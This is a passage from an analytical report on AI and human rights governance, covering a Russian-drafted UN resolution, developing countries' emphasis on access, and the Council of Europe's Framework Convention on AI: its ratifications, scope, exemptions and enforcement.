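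Russia had written the draft. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) puts the abstentions at 42 and names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. It reports that the text calls for respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Western governments had accepted almost the same wording in the American-led resolution of 2024, so the vote is poor evidence that they reject the principle. The choice of sponsors may have reduced support for the draft. Norway's text on human rights defenders passed easily in another committee that month. The full Assembly was due to consider the Russian draft in December.

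Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the draft as support for countries that want a digital future without dictates from a few states and corporations. According to the Russian state outlet Vesti, the draft calls for wider AI access for developing countries.

Many of those countries have reasons to put access first. If most of a country's clinics have no AI, its people may lose more from that than from a biased system. Binding rules could also protect the lead of the countries that already have the chips, data and companies, because a large Californian firm can pay for audits and lawyers much more easily than a start-up in Dhaka. These governments can also present their demand for access as a human rights issue by citing the right to share in the benefits of science.

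Some of these governments might welcome a treaty that required rich states to share technology, so their position isn't opposition to binding law as such. Rich states would probably resist such a treaty. Safeguards are no less urgent where people lack access to the technology. If imported welfare software wrongly stops a family's payments, the harm may be greater in a country with few lawyers and no other source of support.

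### The Council of Europe's treaty

Governments have already written one binding treaty on AI and human rights. The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, but it was still not in force in late October 2026. At that time, the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the United States. The only ratification was the EU's, on 15 May 2026.

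The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts toward the five but not toward the three. Once both requirements are met, the convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the four missing ratifications had all arrived in December 2026, it would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

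Few of the states behind resolution 63/15 could soon join the Council of Europe convention. Austria and Greece are covered through the EU, but the other six members of the core group, including Bangladesh, Egypt and Nepal, have not signed it. States outside the Council of Europe that took no part in the drafting can join only once the convention is in force and all its parties agree to invite them.

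The negotiators chose a treaty with broad principles. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces this choice to a 2020 study by the committee that did the preparatory work. The study gave three reasons: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to accept general ones, and rigid rules could hinder innovation. The treaty has received one ratification in just over two years, so the hope that states would be more willing to commit has not yet been fulfilled.

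#### Companies

Early drafts of the convention applied to public and private actors and gave people specific rights, such as access to records and review by a human. By July 2023, negotiators had removed the direct regulation of companies and most of these rights, according to Stoyanova. Civil society groups blamed the involvement of countries such as the United States. Stoyanova says the influence of individual states is hard to document because their negotiating positions remain confidential.

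In the final text, governments must apply the convention to public authorities and to private firms that act for them. For other companies, governments must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". The official explanatory report allows these measures to be voluntary.

Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private actors. The EU will do so through its AI Act, so the convention may add little to companies' existing obligations there. Ukraine chose other measures. If a private employer's recruitment software unfairly rejected women, Norway would have to apply the convention's principles to the employer, while Ukraine could try to address the problem through a voluntary code. The binding convention may therefore require less of companies in practice than the non-binding Guiding Principles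 recommend.

#### National security, defence and research

The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to AI activities that protect their national security interests. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the national security provision as a "blanket exemption", but says governments must still respect human rights law. An intelligence agency that uses AI to search phone calls would therefore remain bound by the right to privacy. But it could avoid the convention's requirements for documentation and independent oversight, and without these an unlawful search is much harder to discover.

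Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Shany's summary of resolution 63/15 mentions no such exemptions, and the resolution also covers design and development. The non-binding resolution therefore appears to have the wider scope.

#### Bans and enforcement

The convention doesn't ban any use of AI by name. Each government must assess whether a ban, a moratorium or another measure is needed for uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. So a government that considers its own social scoring compatible with these principles doesn't have to ban it.

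Each party to the convention must appoint an independent oversight body with adequate powers and money, and make remedies available for human rights violations. It must also report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and regularly after that. Resolution 63/15 has no comparable reporting system for states. But the convention creates no international court or committee to hear victims' complaints, and governments are to settle disputes about it by negotiation or other peaceful means.

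The convention may affect court decisions even where governments do not ratify it. Stoyanova argues that its principles can guide the interpretation of human rights law, and notes that the European Court of Human Rights regularly uses other Council of Europe treaties in this way. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), a case about trade union rights, the Court took account of treaty provisions that Turkey had never accepted, and ruled against Turkey.
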